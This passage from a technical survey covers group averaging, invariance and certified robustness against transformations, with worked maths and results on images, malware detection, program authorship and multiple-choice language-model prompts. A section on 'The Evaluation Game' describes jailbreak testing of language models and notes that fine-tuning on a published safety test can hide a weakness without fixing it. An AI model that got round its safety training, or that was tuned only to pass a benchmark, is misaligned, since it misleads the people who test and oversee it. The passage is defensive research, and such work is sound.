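Averaging a trained model over the group can make its predictions much worse on such data, even if the true answer is invariant. Suppose the true answer is $x_1$, the group consists of "do nothing" and "change the sign of $x_2$", and $x_2$ is almost equal to $x_1$ in the data. A base model that has learned $0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$ predicts well, but its group average is $0.2x_1$, only a fifth of the true answer. Training on sign-flipped copies would have put all the weight on $x_1$.

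Lawrence and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with more examples than variables. If the invariant and non-invariant features are strongly correlated, the expected error after averaging can grow without limit, while training on transformed data always helps. With more variables than examples, training on transformed data can hurt too.

In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) measured how much averaging lowers accuracy on nine image data sets. Their network has a block of features for each of four orientations, and a quarter-turn of the image only shifts the blocks cyclically. Averaging the scores over the four turns is therefore the same as replacing the weights on the four blocks with their mean. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on average in networks trained from scratch, and by 4.9 points in networks pre-trained on ImageNet.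 The drop was very small on tissue slides, which have no natural top.

Training a network to be invariant from the start worked better. The invariant network beat an ordinary network of the same design on eight of the nine data sets when both were trained from scratch. The exception was scene recognition, where the invariant network scored 27.7% and the ordinary one scored 35.8%. A version that kept the orientation information scored 38.5%.

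### Does averaging merge different objects?

A classifier averaged over a finite group can give two objects different scores whenever neither is a transformed copy of the other. This follows from a theorem in *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2018), which shows that for any compact group acting linearly, averaged networks can approximate every continuous invariant function to any accuracy on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

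1. Let $s$ be the target function and $K$ the set of inputs. Enlarge $K$ by adding every transformed version of its members. The larger set is still closed and bounded.
2. A neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so some network $f$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ on the larger set.
3. Average $f$ over the group. Since $s(gx) = s(x)$, the error $Rf(x) - s(x)$ is the mean of the errors $f(gx) - s(gx)$. None of these exceeds $\varepsilon$, so neither does their mean.

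Take two different orbits, $A$ and $B$, of a finite group. They are finite and disjoint, so some continuous function equals 1 on $A$ and 0 on $B$. Its group average is invariant and has the same values on $A$ and $B$. By the theorem, some averaged network stays within 0.1 of that average, so it scores at least 0.9 on $A$ and at most 0.1 on $B$. The theorem shows that a suitable base model exists, but it doesn't limit the model's size or guarantee that training will find it.

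Many equivariant networks become invariant at an internal layer, which can discard information. A feature detector gives one response for each rotation, and *max pooling* keeps only the largest. Suppose a detector's responses at four angles are 1, 2, 3, 0 on one image and 0, 3, 2, 1 on another. Rotating an image shifts its responses cyclically, so no rotation turns the first list into the second. But both lists have a maximum of 3 and a mean of 1.5, so a classifier that receives only the maximum or only the mean can't tell the images apart.

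Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, replace the maximum with the *G-triple correlation*. If $\Theta(g)$ is the detector's response at the group member $g$, they compute

$$T(g_1, g_2) = \sum_{g \in G} \Theta(g)\,\Theta(g g_1)\,\Theta(g g_2)$$

for all pairs $g_1, g_2$. This is invariant for the same reason as the Reynolds average. With $g_1$ as "do nothing" and $g_2$ as a quarter-turn, each term is the square of one response times the next response. The list 1, 2, 3, 0 gives 2 + 12 + 0 + 0 = 14, while 0, 3, 2, 1 gives 0 + 18 + 4 + 0 = 22.

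The triple correlation is a *complete* invariant: two lists of responses have the same triple correlation only if a member of the group turns one into the other. The proof requires every Fourier coefficient of the responses to be invertible, which for quarter-turns means non-zero. Noisy real data almost certainly meet this condition. However, the network applies the formula to each detector separately, so the theorem doesn't rule out two images having the same triple correlations when their detectors' responses match only after different rotations.

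The triple correlation keeps more information than max pooling but takes more computation. For eight rotations, it produces 36 numbers per detector instead of one, although a related method needs only nine. Replacing max pooling with the triple correlation raised accuracy on rotated handwritten digits from 95.2% to 96.5%.

Sanborn and Miolane then tried to fool both networks by starting from random images and adjusting them until the features entering the final classifier matched those of one of 100 target digits. With max pooling, they found images for every target that matched its features but looked nothing like it. With the triple correlation, every search ended at the target digit or a rotated copy of it. The searches could change the image without limit, so they don't show how the network handles small amounts of noise added to a real digit.

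### Changing the content while the output stays the same

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such inputs *invariance-based adversarial examples*. These change the true label but not the prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. With the upside-down 6, the designer built in the harmful invariance, but Jacobsen and colleagues showed that ordinary training also produces such invariances.

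Jacobsen et al. (2019) trained an invertible network, whose full output determines the input exactly. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the output numbers are class scores, and the predicted class depends only on these. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18, and a gradient search produced similar results for ResNet-152, which isn't invertible.

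Any continuous function that turns about 150,000 pixel values into 1,000 scores must give many inputs the same scores. More surprisingly, natural-looking pictures of different things can get the same scores. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers the main network ignores, while training the main network to leave no information about the label in those numbers.

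Robustness to noise can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold at half brightness, ignores most small changes, but it also ignores a faint stroke that turns a 1 into a 4.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on handwritten digits, the only image data for which strong robustness to noise was then achievable. For each of 100 digits, they searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit per pixel. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and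 an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

With changes limited to 0.4 of the brightness range, the automatic attack changed the human label for 37% of the digits, and changes made by hand did so for 88%. On the automatic examples whose human label changed, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network trained to resist noise of up to 0.3 and 8% for Binary-ABS, another noise defence. These percentages are based on a few dozen images, but every defended network did worse than the undefended one. Networks trained against stronger noise also agreed with people less often.

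One model was certified to classify at least 87% of test examples correctly, with predictions that could not change under noise of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it covered changes large enough to alter the digit. Combining a noise certificate with invariance to a group adds another way to make this mistake. If a model invariant to half-turns labels a 6 correctly, the combined certificate also guarantees that it will label the upside-down 6, which looks like a 9, as a 6.

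When Tramèr and colleagues added small, harmless rotations and shifts to the noise during training, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against strong noise still did worse than the undefended network.

Later work gives a more favourable picture of what noise-robust networks ignore. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for very different images that produce the same response in a chosen unit of a network. On average, the images it found for noise-robust networks were easier to interpret than those for a standard ResNet-50. This doesn't contradict the digit experiments, which tested whether the final label stays the same within a fixed noise limit. A network can learn more meaningful features and still have a noise limit that is too large for some inputs.

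## What if the attacker's transformations are unknown or do not form a group?

Averaging over a set of transformations that isn't a group still helps, but it only limits how much the scores can change instead of keeping them constant. This limit loosens as the attack gets stronger. Defending against one-way changes, such as adding unused code to a program, usually requires other methods. None of these guarantees cover a transformation that the defender has neither listed nor learned.

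### How the group can fail

| Failure | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No inverse | Blur, compression, cropping | The defender can't recreate the original from the attacked copy |
| No uniform weights | Enlarging or shifting by any amount | Infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1 |
| Range not closed | Tilts of up to 30 degrees | Two 30-degree tilts make a 60-degree tilt, which is outside the range |
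| Attacker's group is larger | Mirroring, when the defender averages over quarter-turns only | The mirrored photograph brings in copies that the original average lacks |
| Unknown group | Swapping colour channels, when the defender considered only rotations | The defender doesn't know what to average over |

Blur permanently destroys detail. The average for a sharp photograph includes the sharp copy, which a defender who receives only a blurred version cannot recreate. Complete invariance to blur would be a bad goal anyway, because enough blurring turns any photograph into a uniform patch of its average colour. A continuous classifier whose scores never changed under blur would therefore give the same scores to every photograph with that average colour.

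Scaling does have inverses, since shrinking undoes enlarging, but there is no largest scaling factor, so there is no uniform average over all scales. Canonicalization can still work. In the point-cloud tests described earlier, dividing a 3D shape's coordinates by its average size gave the same accuracy at every scale.

When the attacker's group $G$ is larger than the defender's group $H$, averaging over $H$ still gives partial protection. The averaged model gives $gx$ and $hgx$ the same scores for every $h$ in $H$, so the attacker can reach at most $|G|/|H|$ different sets of scores. For example, quarter-turns and reflections together form a group of eight, so an attacker using them can reach at most two sets of scores if the defender averages over the four quarter-turns. Suppose a two-class model has an average margin of +0.6 over a photograph's quarter-turns and −0.2 over those of its mirror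 image. The attacker can then fool the model averaged over quarter-turns by mirroring the photograph. Averaging over all eight copies gives a margin of +0.2 whichever version the attacker submits.

### What survives when the set is not a group

Let $S$ be a set of $n$ transformations taken from some larger group, and let

$$f_S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in S} f(sx).$$

If the attacker submits $hx$, the model evaluates $f(shx)$ for each $s$. The sum then runs over the shifted set $Sh$, which contains $sh$ for every $s$ in $S$. Any transformation that belongs to both sets contributes the same term before and after the attack, so it cancels:

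$$f_S(hx) - f_S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{t \in Sh \setminus S} f(tx) \;-\; \sum_{t \in S \setminus Sh} f(tx)\right).$$

Here $Sh \setminus S$ contains the transformations that the shift brings in, and $S \setminus Sh$ contains those it pushes out. The two sets have the same size, say $k$. If scores lie between 0 and 1, each sum lies between 0 and $k$, and so

$$|f_S(hx) - f_S(x)| \le \frac{k}{n}.$$

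If $S$ is a group and $h$ belongs to it, then $Sh = S$ and $k = 0$, which is the original guarantee.

Suppose the defender averages over the 61 whole-degree tilts from −30 to +30 degrees, and the attacker tilts the photograph by 5 degrees. The model now averages over tilts from −25 to +35 degrees. The angles from −30 to −26 drop out and those from 31 to 35 replace them, so each score can change by at most 5/61, or about 0.08. The margin is the difference between two scores, so it can change by at most twice as much, about 0.16.

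| Attacker's tilt | Largest change in a score | Largest change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 15° | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 30° | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 61° or more | 1 | 2 |

A photograph with a margin of 0.3 is safe against whole-degree tilts of up to 9 degrees. At 30 degrees the bound is nearly useless, because a photograph needs an almost perfect margin to pass.

For a tilt of 2.5 degrees, the bound rises to 1, because the shifted angles all end in .5 and none match the original ones. Averaging over every angle between −30 and +30, including fractions of a degree, avoids this, because a tilt of $\theta$ degrees then replaces $\theta/60$ of the range. An average over 61 angles comes close to this if the base model's scores vary smoothly between neighbouring degrees. The argument also assumes that tilts combine exactly. Pixel interpolation prevents this, so scores on real photographs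 can change slightly more than the bound allows.

The same bound covers shifts and scalings, which have no uniform average. Averaging over 1,001 positions, from 500 pixels left to 500 pixels right, limits the effect of a 5-pixel shift to 5/1,001, or about 0.005. Widening the range can make the effect of any fixed shift as small as the defender wants, but it requires more model runs and uses copies that are further from the training data. An attacker who can shift without limit can always go beyond the range.

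### Replacing the average with a normal form

An attacker can change a computer program in many ways that have nothing to do with small distances, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or calling a different function that does the same job. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, describe such an attacker by a *relation*, a set of pairs $(x, z)$ in which one step can change $x$ into $z$. The attacker can take any number of steps. A step need not have an inverse or apply to every input, so relations cover far more than groups.

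A classifier withstands this attacker on every input exactly when no single step changes the label, because a chain of label-preserving steps also preserves the label. The proposed defence, *normalize-and-predict*, extends canonicalization to relations by converting each input to a normal form before it reaches the classifier, in both training and use. The prediction on $x$ is robust if every input the attacker can reach from $x$ has the same normal form as $x$.

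The defender has to decide which inputs should share a normal form. The cautious choice groups any two inputs that a chain of steps connects, whatever direction each step runs in. In an earlier paper, *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020), Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues show that this gives full robustness and work out the best accuracy it allows:

$$\sum_{C} \max_{\ell}\; P(x \in C,\; y = \ell),$$

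where $C$ runs over the connected groups and $\ell$ over the labels. Each group gets its most common label, as an orbit does under the error bound in the previous section. Adding another transformation to the attacker's list can merge two groups. That costs nothing if they have the same most common label, and lowers the best possible accuracy if they don't.

This choice can lose more robust accuracy than necessary when transformations can't be reversed. Suppose a bare program template makes up 10% of the data. An attacker can extend it into a harmless tool, which makes up 60%, or a malicious one, which makes up 30%, but can't turn either tool into anything else. Grouping all three forces a single label on them, so robust accuracy is at most 70%. A classifier that labels both tools correctly and fails only on the template reaches 90%.

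The 2022 paper therefore groups only inputs that the attacker can convert into each other in both directions. It proves that this never lowers the best achievable robust accuracy, because a classifier that gives two such inputs different labels is robust at neither, nor at any input from which the attacker can reach them. Grouping can lower clean accuracy, though. For example, malware authors might nearly always call the simpler of two equivalent functions, which makes that function a useful warning sign until an attacker switches to the other one.

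No choice of group can fully defend against blur if two sharp photographs of different things blur into the same grey patch. The classifier can give the patch only one label, so an attacker can fool it on the photograph with the other label. The defender then has to limit how much blur the attacker may use.

### Malware and program authorship

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues tested the method on Sleipnir, a data set of 34,995 malicious and 19,696 harmless Windows programs. The detector's only input is which of 22,761 system functions each program calls. An attacker could add calls that do nothing useful, which is a one-way change, or replace calls with equivalent ones, which is reversible. If 10 of a program's calls each have three interchangeable versions, replacement alone gives 59,049 variants of that program.

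They merged each of nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent functions into a single feature, so replacing a function with an equivalent one does not change the features. They used adversarial training against added calls, since a normal form would have to group malicious programs with harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector missed and the percentage of harmless programs that it flagged.

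| Detector | Missed, no attack | Missed, under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.2 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial training on added calls only | 6.4 | 89.9 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training on both changes | 5.8 | 27.9 | 12.1 |
| Normal form, plus training on added calls | 5.0 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The normal form raises the false alarm rate by nearly two percentage points compared with no defence. Adversarial training on both changes failed mostly against a search through combinations of equivalent calls, which was too slow to include in training. That search can't succeed against merged features, because replacing a call with an equivalent one doesn't change them. However, the proof covers only replaced calls, so a better attack that adds calls could raise the 5.5% figure.

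In a second experiment, the attacker knew more transformations than the defender. The task was to identify which of 204 programmers wrote a piece of C++ code. The attacker could use 42 kinds of rewriting, and the normal form covered 35 of them. The table gives the percentage of programs that each of three recurrent neural networks with the same design attributed to the right author.

| | No defence | Adversarial training | Normal form |
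|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Attack with the 35 covered rewrites | 21.1 | 30.8 | 71.2 |
| Attack with all 42 rewrites | 0.9 | 25.2 | 49.9 |

With exact normal forms, the first two figures in the last column would be equal. They probably differ because the software takes a shortcut, applying rewrites that reduce a chosen count, such as the number of `for` loops, until no more apply. Two versions of a program can then produce different results. The seven uncovered rewrites lower the figure by another 21 points, but the normal form still greatly limits the attacker. Computing it added less than 12 hours to the training time, whereas adversarial training took over 20 days.

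### Scores that can only rise

A malware detector doesn't need invariance, because its attacker wants malicious programs to look harmless, and it doesn't matter if an attack makes a program look more malicious. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) builds on this. If attackers can only increase each feature the detector uses, and the detector's score never falls when a feature increases, then no attack can lower the score.

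The detector needs features that an attacker can't easily reduce. The number of sections in a program file is a safe feature, because an attacker without the source code can easily add sections but has trouble removing them. The proportion of one letter in the program's text is unsafe, because the attacker can lower it by adding text made of other letters. Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features that are hard to reduce. A standard set has several thousand features, so their detector has much less information to work with.

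They also prove a converse. For any detector that is robust in this one-way sense, the features can be processed so that the detector is a never-decreasing function of the processed features. The converse doesn't provide a way to find the right processing, but it means that restricting detectors to such functions rules out no robust detector.

A minimum can do here what the mean does for groups. Let $M$ be the set of all changes that the attacker can make, including doing nothing and any sequence of changes, and define

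$$F(x) = \min_{m \in M} f(mx).$$

Every program the attacker can reach from $hx$ can also be reached from $x$, so $F(hx)$ is a minimum over a subset of the programs used for $F(x)$, and $F(hx) \ge F(x)$. This argument doesn't need inverses, but computing $F$ requires searching everything the attacker could produce, and taking the minimum lowers the scores of malware that has a harmless-looking variant.

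### When tester and trainer use different groups

Two groups can also overlap without either containing the other. Suppose the defender averages over the four quarter-turns and the attacker can turn an ideal image by any multiple of 60 degrees. They share only the turns of 0 and 180 degrees, so the attacker's six angles give up to three different sets of scores. In general, with $q$ equally spaced turns for the defender and $p$ for the attacker, they share $\gcd(p,q)$ turns, and the attacker can reach up to $p/\gcd(p,q)$ sets of scores.

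*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) analyses a similar mismatch in safety testing. A tester looks for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to do something its developers have trained it to refuse. After each round, the trainer fine-tunes the model on the prompts the tester just used, and can add transformed versions of them. The tester and the trainer each create new prompts by applying their own group of transformations. Fine-tuning on a prompt fixes every prompt within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and the tester succeeds in a round if its prompt lies outside the fixed region.

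The mathematical analysis replaces the space of prompts with a circle of circumference 1. The tester moves in steps of $1/p$ and the trainer in steps of $1/q$. The distance between any of the tester's points and any point that the trainer can make from another one is a multiple of

$$\frac{\gcd(p,q)}{pq}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is no larger than this, a transformed prompt helps the trainer only when it lands exactly on one of the tester's points. When $p$ and $q$ have no common factor, it never lands on a new point, so the trainer can only memorise the tester's prompts one at a time, which takes $p$ rounds.

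Take $p = 5$ and $q = 3$. The tester has points at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the trainer can move a point by 1/3 or 2/3. The threshold is 1/15, or about 0.067. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the tester succeeds five times, once at each point. If $\varepsilon = 0.08$, the game can go as follows.

1. The tester tries 0 and succeeds. The trainer fine-tunes on it.
2. The tester tries 0.2 and succeeds. The trainer fine-tunes on it and moves both points by 2/3, to about 0.667 and 0.867. These lie within 0.08 of 0.6 and 0.8, so both of those points are now safe.
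3. The tester tries 0.4, the only point left, and succeeds. The trainer fine-tunes on it.
4. The tester tries 0.6 and fails, and every later attempt fails too.

The threshold depends on the arithmetic of $p$ and $q$ as well as on the size of the groups. With $p = q = 12$, the threshold is 1/12, and a trainer can block the second prompt even if fine-tuning reaches only 0.005, because the two groups are the same. With $p = 12$ and $q = 13$, the threshold is 1/156, and the tester succeeds 12 times if fine-tuning again reaches only 0.005.

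Real prompts don't lie on a circle, but the assumption that fine-tuning has limited reach can be tested. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts. They then tried 2,999 other jailbreaks, sampling ten replies to each, and measured how far each prompt was from the nearest training prompt in the model's internal representation. In all three models, the refusal rate fell as this distance grew. The models' general knowledge scores changed by at most two points, and they refused at most one in 30 harmless requests, so the fine-tuning had not broken them or made them refuse everything. These are small models, and another model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

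A trainer can thus correct a model's failures on the prompts in a published safety test without fixing the underlying weakness. *The Evaluation Game* concludes that a tester should treat a benchmark as an orbit and keep drawing new prompts from it.

There is less evidence that the changes people make to prompts behave like a group. For 13 such changes, a scaling and shift of the prompt's internal representation accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation, and changes that undo each other had nearly opposite shifts. But the fit was poorer for rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Applying rot13 twice restores the text exactly, but applying its fitted map twice restored the representation in only about half of the directions. An approximate fit is enough to motivate the game, but not enough for the Reynolds guarantee.

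### Learning the symmetry from data

A defender who doesn't know which symmetries hold can try to learn them from the training data, but the data often isn't enough to identify them. For example, if all the training photographs are upright, they don't determine the right answer for a sideways one.

Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, address this gap with a learner that starts with a list of known groups, such as quarter-turns, vertical flips and reorderings of the colour channels, and assumes invariance to each one unless the training data contradict it. If the data contain both 6s and 9s, the learner drops the assumption for rotations but can still ignore the order of the colour channels. Mouli and Ribeiro also prove conditions under which ordinary invariance to a group is enough for predictions to carry over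 to transformed inputs absent from training.

Their argument assumes that whoever collected the data varied everything that matters to the label. An attacker would look for cases where they did not. Suppose a system learns to label containers "safe" or "unsafe" from photographs in which every container stands upright. No example shows that an upside-down container is unsafe, so the system treats orientation as irrelevant by default and labels the upside-down container safe.

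Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, look for properties that an attacker can't change without changing the object, such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign. They write each property as a relation between inputs, which need not come from a group. Some properties come from expert knowledge and others from clustering a trained network's internal representations. One classifier determines the property and another chooses among the labels that fit it. On road signs, the system read the shape from laser scans, so an attacker who altered the photograph could no longer get a stop sign classified as a round speed-limit sign. The approach sometimes doubled measured robustness without lowering accuracy, but it assumes the attacker can't tamper with the source of the property.

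A defender who has examples of attacks can learn the attacker's transformations from them. Gimenez and colleagues record how each known attack changes a program's features. If an attack replaces the Windows function CreateFile with CreateFileEx, the first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1. Their system, ERDALT, learns combinations of features that none of the recorded changes can reduce, such as the sum of the two counts. It feeds these combinations to a classifier whose score never falls when they increase. They prove that the detector is robust if the recorded changes include everything the attacker can do. The proof doesn't cover new kinds of change, so they call the system only empirically robust.

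### Certificates for a limited range

Rotations of up to 30 degrees don't form a group, but a certificate can still cover them. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Fischer, Baader and Vechev apply random transformations instead of random pixel noise and certify a range of angles or shifts. Because of interpolation, a certificate for a clean photograph doesn't automatically carry over to the attacked copy that the system receives. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the interpolation error, and for individual photographs they can do so by computing which originals could have produced the received copy.

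Such a certificate doesn't require the transformations to have inverses. For example, *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that Gaussian blurs add when measured by squared radius, so a blur of 3 followed by a blur of 5 is a blur of 8. Suppose the defender blurs each copy by a random amount, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean $m$, and takes a vote in which the correct label's share is $p$.

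If the attacker blurs the photograph by $\alpha$ beforehand, every copy has a total blur of at least $\alpha$. An exponential distribution looks the same beyond any point as it does from the start, so these copies have the same distribution as the defender's original copies with a blur of at least $\alpha$. Those make up a share $e^{-\alpha/m}$ of the originals. In the worst case, all the wrong votes come from them, and the share of wrong votes rises from $1-p$ to $(1-p)\,e^{\alpha/m}$. The correct label keeps its majority as long as

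$$\alpha < m \ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

With $m = 10$ and $p = 0.9$, this covers any added blur up to a squared radius of 16. Li and colleagues found that exponential noise generally certifies a larger range than the other distributions they compared.

Rotation and scaling need a different method, because interpolation keeps them from adding up in this way. Li and colleagues rotate the photograph by many closely spaced angles and certify each copy against pixel noise, as in ordinary randomized smoothing. They prove that the photograph at any angle in between differs from one of these copies by less than the certified amount. The table gives the percentage of 500 ImageNet photographs that each network classified correctly. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly without an attack.

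| Attack | Certified | Defended, under an adaptive attack | Undefended, under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation of up to 30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The defence helps greatly against blur. It barely changes accuracy under rotation attacks, and the undefended network does better against scaling. There the defender gains the proof but loses a lot of accuracy.

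These certificates come from random sampling, so each has a small chance of being wrong. Other methods avoid that risk. They bound each pixel's brightness between two straight lines as the angle changes, then work out what the network can output within those bounds. Super-DeepG, a tool introduced in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), does this much faster. It certified 98 of 100 handwritten digits against rotations of up to 30 degrees in 0.4 seconds each, compared with 211 seconds for its predecessor. It certified 65% of CIFAR-10 photographs against 10 degrees, but only 18% of photographs from TinyImageNet, a harder data set, against 5 degrees.

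Movements of a real camera remain much harder to certify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) treats the picture as a flat surface seen by a camera that moves or turns. For a camera that tips up or down by up to 5 degrees, it certified 5% of handwritten digits, 10% of CIFAR-10 photographs and no traffic signs. The verification ran out of time in 178 of the traffic sign cases, so the zero doesn't mean that every sign can be attacked.

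## Does it work for language models and safety filters?

Group averaging works for language models when the rewritings of a prompt form a group, such as the 24 orders of four answer options. An attacker who can only reorder the options then gains nothing, and accuracy sometimes rises. Ordinary rewordings do not form a group, so averaging over paraphrases gives no guarantee against attacks and improves accuracy modestly at most. This limits its use in filters for harmful requests, because attackers can word their requests however they like.

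### Rewritings that form a group

Most changes to a text have no group structure. The exceptions occur in tasks where the text represents a formal object, such as a list or a graph, and one can transform the object and then print it in a fixed format.

| What changes | Example | Members of the group | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answer options | 4 options | 24 | The letter moves with the option |
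| Order of premises | 10 premises | 3.6 million | No |
| Names of variables in a program | 8 names from a fixed list | 40,320 | No, unless the answer is a name |
| Numbering of graph nodes | 20 nodes | 2.4 × 10^18 | No, unless the answer is a node |

The variable names have to come from a fixed list because there are infinitely many possible names. Details in the text can also break the symmetry. For example, an option that reads "both A and C" becomes wrong when the options change order, unless the software updates the letters inside it.

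When reordering the options changes the letter of the correct answer, the defender needs the equivariant form of the average, which undoes each transformation on the output. Suppose a question asks for the largest planet and offers A Mars, B Jupiter, C Venus and D Earth. In one of the defender's copies Jupiter comes first, and the model answers "A". The defender converts this to "B", Jupiter's letter in the submitted order, before counting the vote. Without this step, a model that picked Jupiter every time would spread its votes evenly over the four letters.

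In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. One call with the original answer order gave 91.8% accuracy, and an aligned vote over 16 random orders gave 94.6%. The same vote without alignment gave 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

### Attacks that reorder the options

Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, tried the possible orders of the options in each multiple-choice question and counted the question as wrong if any order produced a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

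| Model | Original order | Worst order | Vote over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 40.9 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama2-70B | 64.7 | 33.2 | 65.4 |
| InternLM-20B | 59.1 | 29.5 | 60.3 |
| WizardLM-13B | 48.6 | 15.9 | 30.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 31.7 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Because the vote covers the whole group, its accuracy is the same with or without an attack, provided the votes are aligned and the tie-break is safe. Zong and colleagues tried it on nine models. It was more accurate than the worst order for all nine, but more accurate than the original order only for Llama2-70B and InternLM-20B. They call the vote impractical because the number of calls grows factorially with the number of options, which is a fair objection for eight options (40,320 calls) but less so for four (24 calls).

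Falcon-7B's result is odd. The model strongly prefers the first option, answering 71% of questions correctly when the right answer comes first and under 4% when it comes second. A model that always answered "A" would give each option six of the 24 votes, and a random tie-break would then give it 25% accuracy. Perhaps the evaluation counted ties as errors.

A fixed correction for each letter would take far less computation than a vote, but it doesn't stop the attack. Two methods of this kind left Llama2-7B with 5.2% and 6.4% accuracy under attack, about the same as no defence, because the model's bias toward each letter changes with the order of the options. Fine-tuning on shuffled options did better, raising Llama2-7B's accuracy under attack on ARC-Challenge from 8.0% to 47.7%, compared with 15.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

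These models date from 2023, and at least some later ones depend less on order. Tahmasebi and Weber found that Qwen2.5-7B's answers to about a quarter of the ARC-Challenge questions changed under some order. Results on the order of worked examples in a prompt show a similar contrast. *Simple Permutations Can Fool LLaMA* describes an attack that reorders the examples and succeeds nearly 100% of the time, whereas random reorderings changed only 6% to 8% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in a sentiment task. However, random reordering is a weaker test than a deliberate search.

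### Why sampling the same prompt again is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and answers. *Self-consistency*, a common way to use extra computation, samples many answers to one prompt and takes the most frequent. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that this method cannot, in general, replace rewriting the prompt.

Two models can behave identically on the prompt as submitted, with both undecided between "yes" and "no". On every other version of the prompt, the first model may favour "yes" and the second "no", so the group average is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. Someone who samples only the submitted version can't tell the models apart, however many samples they draw. If the two models are equally likely, any method of guessing the group average from those samples is wrong at least half the time.

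The theorem is about recovering the group average, which may itself be wrong. How much rewriting helps in practice depends on the model and the task.

### How many rewritings are enough

Averaging over all the numberings of a 20-node graph is out of reach, so the defender has to sample. Tahmasebi and Weber's earlier work on averaging complexity had already shown that the sample need only grow with the logarithm of the group's size. The new bound holds for every prompt separately, and for any rule that turns the sampled answers into scores. Let $f_S$ be the average over a random set $S$ of rewritings. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

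$$\|f_S - Rf\| \le \frac{8}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|G|/\delta)}{|S|}}\;\|f - Rf\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root-mean-square size over all versions of the prompt.

The proof treats the model's scores on all versions of a prompt as a list of $|G|$ numbers. Each rewriting shuffles this list, so it acts as a permutation matrix. Averaging over the sample means averaging $|S|$ random permutation matrices, and the expected value of this average is the full group average. A matrix form of Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability that the sample average is far from its expected value. The bound contains the dimension $|G|$ as a factor, which becomes $\ln|G|$ when we solve for the sample size. The argument doesn't depend on the model, so the same set of rewritings works for every model.

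Suppose the prompt describes a graph with 20 numbered nodes, and the defender wants a relative error of 0.5 with a failure probability of 0.01. Since $\ln(20!) \approx 42.3$ and $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, the bound requires

$$|S| \ge \frac{64}{9}\cdot\frac{46.9}{0.5^2} \approx 1{,}335.$$

The factor 8/3 is loose, and an intermediate inequality in the proof gives only about 445 rewritings. Real models need far fewer. On graphs with 8 to 32 nodes, the measured relative error of Qwen2.5-7B was within about 10% of $1/\sqrt{|S|}$, which suggests that about four rewritings are enough for an error of 0.5. The bound is much larger because the same sample of rewritings has to work for every function, including those on which it does worst.

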